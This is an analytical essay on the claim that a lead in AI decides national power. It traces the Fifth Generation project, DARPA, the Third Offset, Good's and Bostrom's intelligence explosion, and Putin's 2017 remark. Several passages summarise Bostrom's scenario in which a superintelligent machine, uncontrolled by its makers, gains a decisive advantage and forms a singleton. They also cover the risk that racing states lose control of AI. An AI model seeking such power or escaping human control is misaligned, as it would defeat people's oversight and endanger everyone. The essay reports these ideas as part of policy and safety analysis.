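# The claim that leading in AI decides national power: where it came from and what it rests on

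## What does it mean to say that a lead in AI is decisive?

Since 2017, politicians, military officers, government commissions and technology executives have claimed that the country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) will dominate the others. In the United States, where officials usually see China as the rival, people use the claim to argue for lighter regulation and faster building. Those who make the claim tend to describe AI development as an AI race, a contest between states that one of them can win. They agree much less on what a country has to lead in and what it gains by leading.

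The claim has taken different forms. In September 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever becomes "the leader in this sphere will be the ruler of the world", in the wording of the Associated Press report *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence will be the ruler* (2017). In the opening lines of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration wrote that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". On 14 September 2026, President Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on his social network, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*.

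Putin said the leader in AI would rule the world. The White House made a weaker claim, that the leader would set standards and reap broad benefits. A country can do that without ruling others, and the country in second place may benefit too. The White House also tied these gains to the size of a country's AI "ecosystem", which seems to cover everything from chips to models to applications, whereas Putin spoke only of leadership in a "sphere". Trump didn't say how to measure a lead or what the leader would gain. He then said that the United States is ahead of China and everyone else, but not why that matters. Others have supplied reasons for him. Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) credits him with an argument about economic strength, military dominance and global power, but the remarks it quotes contain no such argument.

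An AI lead means being ahead of a rival state in AI, and the measure may be published research, the best models, the supply of advanced chips, the number of firms and agencies that use AI, or weapons in the field. A country can be first on one of these and behind on another. The White House acknowledged something similar later in the action plan, writing that slow adoption, especially in large established organisations, was holding the United States back more than any shortage of models.

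### Three forms of the claim

Most statements that a lead is decisive belong to one of three types, or mix them.

In the economic form of the claim, the AI leader gains lasting wealth, market share and control of technical standards. In the military form, the side with better military AI gains superiority in war. The White House combined the two in a single phrase, which becomes the even vaguer "economic and security benefits" on the government's web page for the *AI Action Plan*.

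In the AGI form of the claim, the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gains a dominance that others cannot reverse. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The idea that AGI would lead to superintelligence is a hypothesis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that AI systems that help with AI research could produce better systems, which would then do the next round of research better still. The same loop might run through chip design and manufacture. Researchers call the resulting rapid rise in capability an intelligence explosion. If it happened, a state a few months ahead at the start could be far ahead at the end, perhaps far enough to hold what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls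 a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to allow complete world domination.

The stakes differ in kind between the economic, military and AGI forms of the claim. Under the economic form, a country that loses is poorer than it might have been, though it may still be richer than it was. Under the military form, it would lose a war if one broke out. Under the AGI form, it may have no second chance, so believers in that form often accept sacrifices and dangers that would look absurd if only market share were at stake.

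### What has to be true

For a lead in AI to be decisive, in any form of the claim, AI must have large effects, those effects must turn into power, the lead must last, and rivals must be unable to counter it. What these conditions mean depends on the form.

| | Economic form | Military form | AGI form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effects | AI raises output or creates industries on a large scale | AI changes who wins battles | AI improves AI, and capability climbs steeply |
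| Effects turn into power | Firms at home keep the profits; the state can tax them or set rules for others | Armed forces buy the systems, train with them and reorganise around them | The state controls the system and can turn its output into weapons, goods or political control |
| The lead lasts | For years or decades, against imitation | Until the war is over | Until the gap is too wide to close |
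| Rivals cannot counter it | They cannot buy, copy or adopt their way level | Jamming, decoys, greater numbers or a nuclear threat do not offset it | They cannot steal the system, sabotage it or strike first |

Large effects are the easiest of the four to defend, at least as a possibility. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts who put a 50 per cent chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. These are opinions about the future, and estimates of when AGI will arrive have since moved much closer. But large effects alone don't show that leading matters. In another post of 14 September 2026, reproduced in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026), Trump predicted that AI and data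 centres would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". Even if he is right, a country that buys AI from abroad might still do very well out of it, just as countries that never invented the electric motor have run their factories on it.

Sceptics of rapid change tend to object to the step from effects to power, because even brilliant ideas take time to get through procurement and production and into practice. This process is called diffusion, the spread and use of a technology through an economy or an armed force, as distinct from its invention. A state with the best models could lose to one that has good models and diffuses them faster. The objection is strongest against the economic and military forms of the claim. Someone who holds the AGI form can reply that a superintelligent system would find ways to shorten the delays, though that assumes a lot about how quickly factories,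 mines and ministries can change.

The three forms of the claim differ in how long the lead must last. The economic form needs the longest lead, since wealth builds up slowly and imitators have years to catch up. The military form needs a lead that lasts through one war. The AGI form needs hardly any lead at the outset, because the intelligence explosion is supposed to widen it. This form therefore depends entirely on that explosion and on secrecy while it runs. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think that spies could make any advantage short-lived.

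Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the idea that rivals could not counter a leader in AI. A state that can still destroy its rival's cities after an attack is difficult to dominate, however advanced the rival's AI. Some think AI could change this by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Nobody can test either position at present. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming strike, even if unfounded, could make a state quick to launch its weapons in a crisis.

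Because the claim needs all four conditions to hold, it is less likely to be true than any one of them. A reader who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance, supposing that the ones before it hold, should give the whole claim a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. A lead that fails a condition isn't decisive, but it may still be well worth having, even if it lasts only five years or rivals can offset half of it. The policies that make sense for such a lead are different from those that make sense for a permanent one.

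### Relative gains and the security dilemma

A state can judge an agreement by its own gain or by how that gain compares with a rival's, a measure that scholars of international relations call relative gains. The comparison matters because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy and can spend its larger share on weapons. One way to write this is U = V − k(W − V), where U is the agreement's value to the state, V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's, and k is how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement on AI would bring a gain of 3 to Washington and 5 to Beijing. If k is 0, Washington values the deal at 3 and signs. If k is 2, it values the deal at 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and refuses, even though both countries would have gained. Washington refuses whenever k is above 1.5. A government convinced that a small lead in AI is decisive has, in effect, a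 very large k, so it will accept only deals that keep the gap as it is or move it in its own favour.

In a security dilemma, states can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants domination. One state arms itself to feel safe. Its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and builds up in turn, so both spend more and feel less safe. The problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to meet the second condition, since the same data centre can serve a hospital or a cyber command. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is also hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes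 hold, in which case American belief in the race would have helped cause it.

Together, these two ideas explain why cooperation looks so risky to a state that thinks a lead is decisive. Suppose an agreement to slow down is worth 10 to the state, in any unit, and lasting domination by a rival would be a loss of 1,000. If the rival might cheat and get ahead undetected, the agreement is worthwhile only while the chance of that is below 1 per cent. If falling behind would instead be a loss of 50, which is bad but recoverable, the state can accept a 20 per cent chance of cheating. The difference comes entirely from what the state believes a lead does, whether or not that belief is correct.

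Rendall and colleagues' main objection is that the calculation leaves out the dangers of racing itself. States in a hurry would have less time to work out how to keep advanced AI under human control, and would move people and money away from that work. They would also keep more secrets and find it harder to cooperate on safety. If nobody controlled the resulting system, every state would lose, including the winner of the race. With a 5 per cent chance of successful cheating, the agreement carries an expected loss of 50 against its benefit of 10. But if losing control also meant a loss of 1,000, and the agreement made that four percentage points less likely, the benefit would rise to 50 and equal the expected loss. So even someone who accepts that a lead is decisive has to assess the safety risks before concluding that a state should race.

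Some believers have recognised this and still chosen to race, or fear that governments will. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Some forms of cooperation would require states to give up less. Rendall and colleagues favour joint safety research because it raises the chance that whoever reaches superintelligence first knows how to control it, which a state can want even while it hopes to be first. They also mention that AGI might help governments monitor arms control agreements, which would make cheating harder to hide.

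### Telling an argument from a repetition

A reader can judge whether a text supports its claim by checking whether it explains the steps by which a lead in AI would produce dominance, gives evidence that any of those steps works, and answers any objection. Some texts only cite someone else who made the same claim. How confidently a text is written has no bearing on whether it supports its claim.

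An argument gives a mechanism or evidence, an assertion gives neither, and a repetition relies on someone else's statement. Answering an objection does not change a text's class, but it is a good sign that the author has thought about how the claim could fail. A general who cites the results of a trial is offering evidence, while one who cites a president's opinion is repeating it. The labels don't indicate whether a claim is true, since a slogan may turn out to be right and a careful argument wrong.

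An imaginary minister says, "The nation that leads in AI will lead the world for the rest of this century, and even our rivals admit it." The minister does not say what leading in AI means, so no one can check which nation is ahead. "Lead the world" could mean any of the three forms. The minister gives no reason why the lead would last "for the rest of this century". The only support is that rivals agree, and the minister does not report why they agree, so the sentence is a repetition. Without the clause about rivals, it would be an assertion.

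Suppose the minister continues, "The first country to automate chip design will bring out each new generation of chips before others can copy the last one." This is an argument in the economic form, and its mechanism is specific enough to challenge. One can ask how long copying takes, whether the chipmakers would sell to the rival anyway, and whether design, rather than building the factory, is what holds up a new generation. If the minister adds that AI cut design time by half at one national firm last year, that is evidence that AI has a large effect on design, but not that the lead would last. The claim that it would last was the boldest part of the original sentence, and it is still supported only by the mechanism. To support that part, the minister would need to show that rivals take longer to copy a chip than the leader takes to replace it, and explain why they could not adopt the same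 design tools.

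## Was the idea new in 2017?

When Putin spoke in 2017, the idea that a lead in AI would give one country power over the rest was more than thirty years old. In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that Japan was about to take that lead. Soviet and American officers at the time thought that electronics would transform war. Separately, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about a machine that could design better machines than itself, and half a century later Nick Bostrom developed that idea into an argument about world domination.

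### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build computers that could converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, and draw inferences. It planned to spend about $450 million and expected companies to contribute at least as much. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), in *The fifth generation*, a magazine version of their book, predicted that the machines would give Japan "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world", perhaps by the middle of the 1990s. They wrote that superiority in this technology would bring such an advantage in both national economics and warfare.

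Most of their argument was economic. They held that knowledge was replacing land, labour and capital as the source of national wealth, and that most workers in rich countries already did knowledge work. Machines that made those workers many times more productive would lift the whole economy. Japan would also design better cars and appliances by putting more knowledge into them, so it could dominate old markets as well as new ones. And computers were doubling in power and halving in price about every two years, too fast for a country to delay. They said little about war beyond remarking that one smart missile can destroy a battleship.

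Their argument is weakest on how long the lead would last. They wrote that knowledge technology turns a small advantage into a decisive one, but did not explain why the gap would keep growing. By their own account, the United States had invented this technology and dominated computing for decades, yet Japan could overtake it in about ten years. If so, Japan might lose its lead just as quickly.

Reviewers repeated the warning. In the New York Times, Lehmann-Haupt (1983) described computers so powerful that they would amount to "a new and revolutionary form of wealth". The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* presented the book as news from a "race for dominance in Information Age technology". Japan's stated aims were more modest. The announcement that Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote mentions bargaining power and Japan's duty as an economic power. Japan also wanted to refute the accusation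 that it only exploited imported knowledge, according to an evaluation by the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro (1992).

The project ran until 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that it cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers. It did not produce the promised AI. Tokyo Weekender counts 382 patents and 100 free software packages among the project's results, along with progress in parallel processing, which splits a calculation among many processors. Watkins, drawing on a New York Times report of June 1992, adds that the project trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were therefore wrong about who would lead in the 1990s and how soon the machines would come. Japan never had such machines, so the project did not test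 whether they would have given it dominance.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The book had a quicker effect in Washington. Feigenbaum took his warning to a committee of the House of Representatives, where he called reasoning machines "the manifest destiny of computing". *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme that followed, describes how the warning helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He advised Cooper, who was asking for $50 million for the first year, to spend substantially more.

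Cooper did not share the alarm. He and Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had conceived the programme, had visited Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong track, but they used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper said later. In Kahn's draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had already replaced Japan as the reason for acting. The officials named whichever rival suited the audience, so how often they named Japan is poor evidence of how much they feared it.

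DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. DARPA argued that American forces relied on computers to counter larger armies and that faster weapons left commanders less time to decide, but that existing programs could not adapt to surprises. Its example was a radar in a recent conflict. Enemy aircraft approached in groups of four and then split in four directions, and the radar lost all of them because it tried to follow the centre of the group. Engineers at home needed several days to write and deliver new software. DARPA thought a machine that could reason would let the forces in the field make such a correction themselves.

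DARPA chose three applications to advance the technology: a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help manage a naval battle. It said success would give the United States new defences against "massed forces", make a major war less likely and open large commercial markets. These predictions combine the military and economic forms of the claim, but DARPA promised much less than dominance over every other country.

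Two experienced engineers who reviewed the plan for the Pentagon's Defense Science Board doubted its premise. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, feared it would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not ready to be solved. Robert Everett, president of the research corporation MITRE, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than faster machines. Congress still funded the programme. Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing between 1983 and 1993 without achieving machine intelligence, though some of the hardware research succeeded. Managers dropped the weak parts and continued the rest as "high performance computing".

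### From Ogarkov to the Third Offset

The Soviet General Staff was also watching American electronics. Its chief, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* in May 1984 that long-range guided weapons, unmanned aircraft and electronic control systems could make conventional weapons at least ten times more destructive, bringing them close in effect to weapons of mass destruction. Soviet writers called the change a military-technical revolution and put the "reconnaissance-strike complex" at its centre. In this system, sensors find a target, computers assign a weapon and a missile hits the target within minutes. It threatened the Soviet plan for a European war, which relied on large numbers of tanks arriving in waves. AI was a small part of the idea, as one component of automated control.

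Ogarkov lost his post in September 1984, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without having fought the war he described. His ideas survived in the Pentagon, where Andrew Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small staff that compared American strength with that of rivals. Marshall came to prefer the term "revolution in military affairs" because it emphasised technology less. Andrew Krepinevich, who wrote the office's 1992 assessment, surveyed ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century in his essay "Cavalry to Computer" (1994). He argued that new technology changes war only when armed forces also adopt new methods and reorganise around them. He also found that the first to gain an advantage kept it for shorter and shorter periods, which counts against any claim that a military lead will be permanent.

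The Gulf War of 1991 looked like proof of the revolution. An American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for over five weeks, often with guided weapons, and then drove them out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of about 100 hours with few losses. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in "Victory Misplaced" (1996) that technology produced such a one-sided result only because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions poorly, and that a more skilful enemy would have suffered far less. Later wars also showed that weaker opponents could respond to American superiority by fighting differently. American forces defeated the Taliban government in 2001 and the Iraqi army in 2003 within weeks, but then fought insurgents for years, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

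By the 2010s China and Russia had precision missiles of their own, which could threaten the bases and aircraft carriers that American forces depended on. The US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, responded in November 2014 with a programme to restore America's military advantage, which became known as the Third Offset Strategy. The name referred to two earlier efforts to offset larger Soviet forces, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision weapons from the 1970s.

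Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put AI and autonomy at the centre of the third offset strategy. He wanted learning systems that could respond to cyber or missile attacks faster than people can, computers that help commanders decide, and crewed aircraft that fly alongside uncrewed ones. Work often cited a form of chess played by teams of people and computers, in which amateurs who worked well with their machines had beaten grandmasters. Those wins are evidence that the combination can be powerful, though chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, which is seldom true in war.

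The Third Offset was meant to deter a major war by making victory look unlikely to an attacker. Hagel and Work also recognised that commercial companies, rather than the Pentagon, were now producing much of the technology, so rivals could get it too. The Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion on it over five years. The Trump administration, which took office in 2017, stopped using the name but kept many of the projects. Officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had followed the strategy closely and were developing ideas of their own. No war between major powers has tested the strategy's central prediction.

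### The intelligence explosion

In his 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good considered what such a machine would mean for humanity and did not discuss which country would build it. Good, who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that people would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times what he reckoned the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth, but admitted that the value might turn out to be negative.

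Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this into an argument about power. He began with how quickly a machine might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a rise he called the takeoff. He defined the rate of improvement as optimisation power (the effort and skill applied to improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement).

In a simple version of the formula, a system of intelligence *I* does nearly all its own design work, so the effort applied equals *I*. If recalcitrance stays at a constant *k*, the rate of improvement is *I*/*k*, and intelligence doubles every 0.69*k*, or about every eight months if *k* is one year. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it equals *kI*, the rate is 1/*k*, and intelligence grows at a steady pace with no explosion. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could well be low near the human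 level and considered a slow takeoff less likely, but neither view follows from the formula itself.

The next step compares the length of the takeoff with the size of the lead. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts two weeks, the first project finishes long before the second begins, but if it lasts ten years, the two takeoffs overlap for most of that time. Past races give some idea of how long a lead might be. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. Leads of that size would be more than enough in a takeoff lasting days and almost useless in one lasting decades. Between those extremes, spying and copying could close the gap, while the leader's own improvements could widen it.

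A project that finishes alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom supposed that a superintelligent system could be far better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking, research and making money. It could use one of these abilities to acquire the others, so it would not need to start with an army or a large economy.

In the last step, whoever has the advantage uses it to form what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Having the advantage does not guarantee this step. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take over the world, though it is uncertain whether it could have. Bostrom thought human organisations hold back because they fear failure, disagree internally or care about other things. He expected a superintelligent machine pursuing its own goal to have fewer such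 restraints.

None of these steps requires a state. The speed of takeoff depends on the technology, and the lead could belong to a company, a university group or a government. The decisive advantage belongs to the project, or to the machine if its makers cannot control it, and the singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or the machine itself. The conclusion that the first *country* to build such a system will dominate also assumes that its government controls the project and that the project controls the machine. Much of Bostrom's book is about how hard it would be to control the machine.

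The argument depends on its first step, which El Louadi (2025) rejects in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He argues that no system had shown sustained self-improvement without human direction, and that experiments designed to produce it gave small gains and then levelled off. He also points out that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. In Bostrom's terms this would mean rising recalcitrance, but MMLU is a poor gauge of that because its top mark is 100 and gains must shrink as scores approach it. El Louadi's evidence also ends in November 2025 and concerns systems that people were improving, whereas the intelligence explosion is supposed to start only when systems do most of the improving themselves.

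### Where the two lines met

The military and industrial line and the theoretical one stayed largely separate before 2017, but they overlapped in places. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the world stood before a "singularity", meaning an event that makes prediction impossible, but they did not describe a machine that improves itself. DARPA came closer in 1983, when it proposed using the newest computers to design their successors and so speed up the whole programme. People remained in charge of the process, and DARPA expected it to bring better tools and shorter delays. Work's case for the Third Offset likewise rested on machines that help people fight.

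Bostrom mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project in his history of AI as one of the field's cycles of hope and disappointment, but drew no lesson from it about national power. Later in the book, he wrote that he expected a state to try to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to a takeoff. He thought a powerful state might also use theft, bribery or even conquest to acquire projects abroad. These passages contain most of the elements of a national race to superintelligence, though Bostrom considered such a race dangerous and hoped for international collaboration. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the idea of an intelligence explosion to argue that the United States had to win.

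## What did Putin say in 2017, and how did it become the standard quotation?

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin gave an "open lesson" in Yaroslavl that schools across the country could watch online. He told the pupils that AI was the future of Russia and of all humankind, that it brought huge opportunities but also threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever became the leader in this field would become the ruler of the world. Most people who have quoted him since leave out what he said next, that he would not want anyone to hold a monopoly, and that if Russia came to lead it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology.

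### The open lesson

The lesson was part of a careers event. According to the Presidential Library's *President of Russia* (2017), staff from the space corporation Roscosmos, the nuclear corporation Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a research centre, were there to help talented pupils choose a profession. The children watched videos about nuclear icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine. In *Putin lectures Russian schoolchildren*, Sherwin (2017) suggested that, with elections approaching, the Kremlin may also have wanted to show that it had not lost control of young people.

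In his opening remarks, recorded in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), Putin told the pupils that some countries had far more people than Russia, and others had better technology, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He described these countries as competitors, not enemies. He also listed promising fields of work, including space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science, but did not mention AI among them.

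The Kremlin's English text stops there, before the passage about AI, and it is unclear whether the Kremlin ever published the rest of the Yaroslavl exchange. English readers have therefore relied on journalists' translations, chiefly those in *Whoever leads in AI will rule the world*, from the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT, and *Putin* (2017), from the American news agency AP. The news site GantNews carried a third. Six weeks before the Yaroslavl exchange, the Kremlin had published *Meeting with students from Sirius Educational Centre* (2017), in which Putin told students at a centre for gifted children in Sochi that AI was a key area of development.

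| | RT | AP | GantNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | "difficult to predict" | "difficult to predict now" | "difficult to foresee today" |
| The leader | "will become the ruler of the world" | "will be the ruler of the world" | "will become the ruler of the world" |
| Monopoly | Putin would not like to see anyone "monopolize" the field | "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" | Better to keep a monopoly out of any particular "pair of hands" |
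| Sharing | As "we share our nuclear technologies today" | Russia would share its know-how with other nations | As Russia does "with atomic and nuclear technology" |

The wordings differ enough to look like separate translations, and they agree on the substance, so there is little doubt that he made all four points. The journalists' paraphrases vary more. AP opened by attributing to Putin the view that whoever reaches a "breakthrough" in AI will dominate the world, and RT wrote of whoever "masters it first". Both phrases suggest a single event that ends the contest, which is close to the AGI form of the claim. In the sentence they quoted, Putin spoke only of a leader, which could later be overtaken.

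AP also reported Putin's prediction that drones would fight the wars of the future, and that "when one party's drones are destroyed by drones of another" the losing side would have to surrender. RT left this out of both its first version and the longer one it posted 35 minutes later.

### Did he give a reason?

None of these reports includes a reason why the leader in AI would rule the world, so Putin's famous sentence counts as an assertion in this report.

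Putin's prediction about drones is the closest he came to giving a reason for his claim. If AI makes better drones, and the side that loses its drones must surrender, then better AI wins wars. But Putin did not make that connection in the words the agencies quoted, and *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, from the defence news site The War Zone, judged that he was not talking specifically about military uses of AI. The prediction is also doubtful, because it assumes that an army without drones has nothing else to fight with. Russia, which has nuclear weapons, would be very unlikely to surrender for that reason. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have lost many drones and built more.

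Putin's offer to share the technology fits poorly with his claim, since a country that gave AI away would lose the lead that was supposed to make it ruler of the world. His comparison with nuclear technology may explain how he could say both. Russia exports reactors but keeps its weapon designs to itself, and a country that buys a reactor often depends on the seller for fuel and maintenance for decades. Sharing AI in this way would leave the leader well ahead. The offer also committed Russia to little, since it was not close to leading in AI.

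Figures published two years later show how far behind Russia was. Kalyaev (2019), a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, wrote in *Искусственный интеллект* ("Artificial Intelligence") that China was spending about $20 billion a year on AI research, and the largest American companies and venture funds about $25 billion. Russia, he wrote, was trying not to fall behind the leaders. In May 2019 Putin and his ministers were discussing a state investment of up to $1.4 billion over several years, less than a tenth of Kalyaev's figure for one year in China. Such estimates rarely count the same things, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A country so far behind has good reason to dislike monopolies, and Putin's wish that nobody should hold one may have been the most practical part of what he told the children.

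### What he said later

Putin called for a national AI programme in his address to parliament in February 2019. On 30 May he discussed a draft at School 21, a Moscow programming school that the state had set up with Sberbank, the country's largest bank. There he repeated the claim, this time with a reason. In the translation given in TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* (2019), he said that AI allows "real-time, quick decision-making based on the analysis of huge amounts of information", which brings tremendous advantages. If someone could have a monopoly in AI, he said, "they will rule the world".

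Putin's condition had changed from being the leader in AI to having a monopoly on it, which is much harder to achieve. His reason, that AI speeds up decisions, supports only the claim about a monopoly. If two rivals both have good AI, both decide quickly, and having the slightly better system may help very little. If only one of them has it, the advantage could be large. Even then, his argument is thin, because he did not explain how anyone would get or keep a monopoly, or how quick decisions help a government that lacks the soldiers or factories to carry them out. He said that the consequences were "clear to all of us".

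Putin had spoken of a monopoly, but the American defence press went back to the idea of a lead. Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) described Putin as believing that AI would give unprecedented power, including military power, to any government with a big enough lead. He did mention defence at the meeting, but in a different context. He said Russia needed "technological sovereignty" in AI for the sake of its businesses, quality of life and security.

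This became the theme of the national strategy that Putin approved in October 2019. Sberbank wrote the draft, which concentrated on science, universities and healthcare, according to Bendett's *Sneak Preview* (2019). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the final text as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy makes the argument in its economic form. It says that a few leading participants in the world AI market were trying to secure their dominance and gain lasting advantages by raising barriers against everyone else. Russia therefore had to join the "group of world leaders" to keep its technological independence, and would otherwise fall behind economically and technologically.

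That claim is more careful than the one Putin made in Yaroslavl. It names a mechanism, barriers to entry, and allows for several leaders at once. It says that a country that lags loses income and independence. The document did not present world rule as the prize in its account of the market, and it treated AGI as a difficult scientific problem whose solution could do harm as well as good. But it gave no evidence that the barriers would last, and it noted elsewhere that open-source tools were widely available, which counts against their lasting.

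His later statements mostly follow the strategy. At a conference in 2020 he called AI the basis of humanity's next leap forward and compared its risks with those of nuclear energy, according to an extract from the transcript headed *Человек должен контролировать машины* ("Humans must control machines"). By November 2023 the monopoly he warned against was a Western one. AP reported that he wanted to prevent it because systems trained on Western data reflected Western ethics and policies to which Russia objected. In November 2025 he said that Russia could not allow itself to depend on foreign neural networks and called this a matter of sovereignty, according to Sputnik's *Russia Cannot be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks, It's Matter of Sovereignty* (2025).

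In August 2026 Putin again spoke about AI to students, this time in Novosibirsk, with some young teachers also in the audience. He worried about a division between people rather than between states, in which AI might separate an intellectual elite from a mass who "just press buttons and don't think about anything", as NeMoskva's *Gray matter is shrinking* (2026) reported.

### How others used the sentence

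Many of the first reports were fairly complete. *Putin*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, kept Putin's remarks about monopoly, sharing and drones. Other outlets added to what he said. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* opened with the statement that "the country" that masters AI would rule the world and be the "leader in military might". Reading "whoever" as a country is reasonable, since Putin went on to talk about Russia becoming the leader, but the reporter added the part about military might. By 4 September some outlets were reporting that Putin had announced Russia would use AI to take over the world. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, corrected them in Fortune by quoting the passages on monopoly and sharing. He took the remark as a warning and discussed it alongside Nick Bostrom's fears about superintelligence.

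Elon Musk drew a different warning from it on the same day. He wrote that competition between states for superiority in AI was the "most likely cause of WW3", in a post reproduced in The Moscow Times' *After Putin's AI Comments, Elon Musk Imagines World War III* (2017). He feared what states would do to one another if they believed that the leader in AI would rule, but he did not endorse that idea himself. A few weeks earlier he had quarrelled in public with Mark Zuckerberg over the dangers of AI, and in August he had joined more than a hundred other technology leaders in asking the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. Several of the September reports mention one or other of these episodes, and journalists already writing about them had an obvious use for a line about AI from the president of Russia.

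Within two weeks, publications had begun to shorten the quotation. The War Zone, writing about autonomous weapons, kept Putin's remarks about drones and his promise to share but left out his remark about a monopoly. On 13 September, Trusted Insight's *The rise of AI is sparking an international arms race* (2017) quoted him as saying that AI was the future of all mankind and that its leader would rule the world, with an ellipsis in place of the sentence about opportunities and threats. Under that headline, the shortened quotation served as evidence that a race had begun. East-West Digital News' *Putin to Russian students* gave that reading more support by setting the remark beside a Russian defence ministry plan to supply the army with AI-powered robotic units by 2025. It also noted that the army's existing robots and drones still needed a remote operator.

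Scholars and executives then took up the quotation. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) opens with it, as a sign that AI had moved to the forefront of international politics. The paper includes Putin's mention of threats but omits his comment about monopoly. In January 2019 someone at a BBC event in London asked Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, about the "ruler of the world" prediction, according to an article reposted by Climateer Investing (2019). By then people could recognize the remark from those four words. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was still using the quotation in a newspaper essay in 2024.

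The business author Bernard Marr suggested a milder reading on the LSE Business Review blog, in which Putin may have been praising what AI could do for business and society, and the rulers he had in mind may have been new business and social leaders rather than states. Marr thought Putin most likely meant it both ways. The setting gives the milder reading some support, since Putin was speaking at a careers event and had just told the pupils that he was talking about competitors, not enemies. But he had also told them that Russia's sovereignty depended on new advances, and he moved from AI to the question of who surrenders in a drone war, neither of which he would have needed if he only wanted to recommend a profession.

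Putin's sentence is some evidence of what a rival government believed, which matters in a security dilemma. It is not evidence that a lead in AI brings dominance, because he gave no mechanism and had no special knowledge of the technology. Even as evidence of belief, its meaning changes when the next two sentences are left out. An official in Washington who read only the famous sentence would see a rival who wants to rule the world. With the next two restored, the same official would see the president of a weaker country asking that nobody rule it, and would still have to decide whether to believe him.

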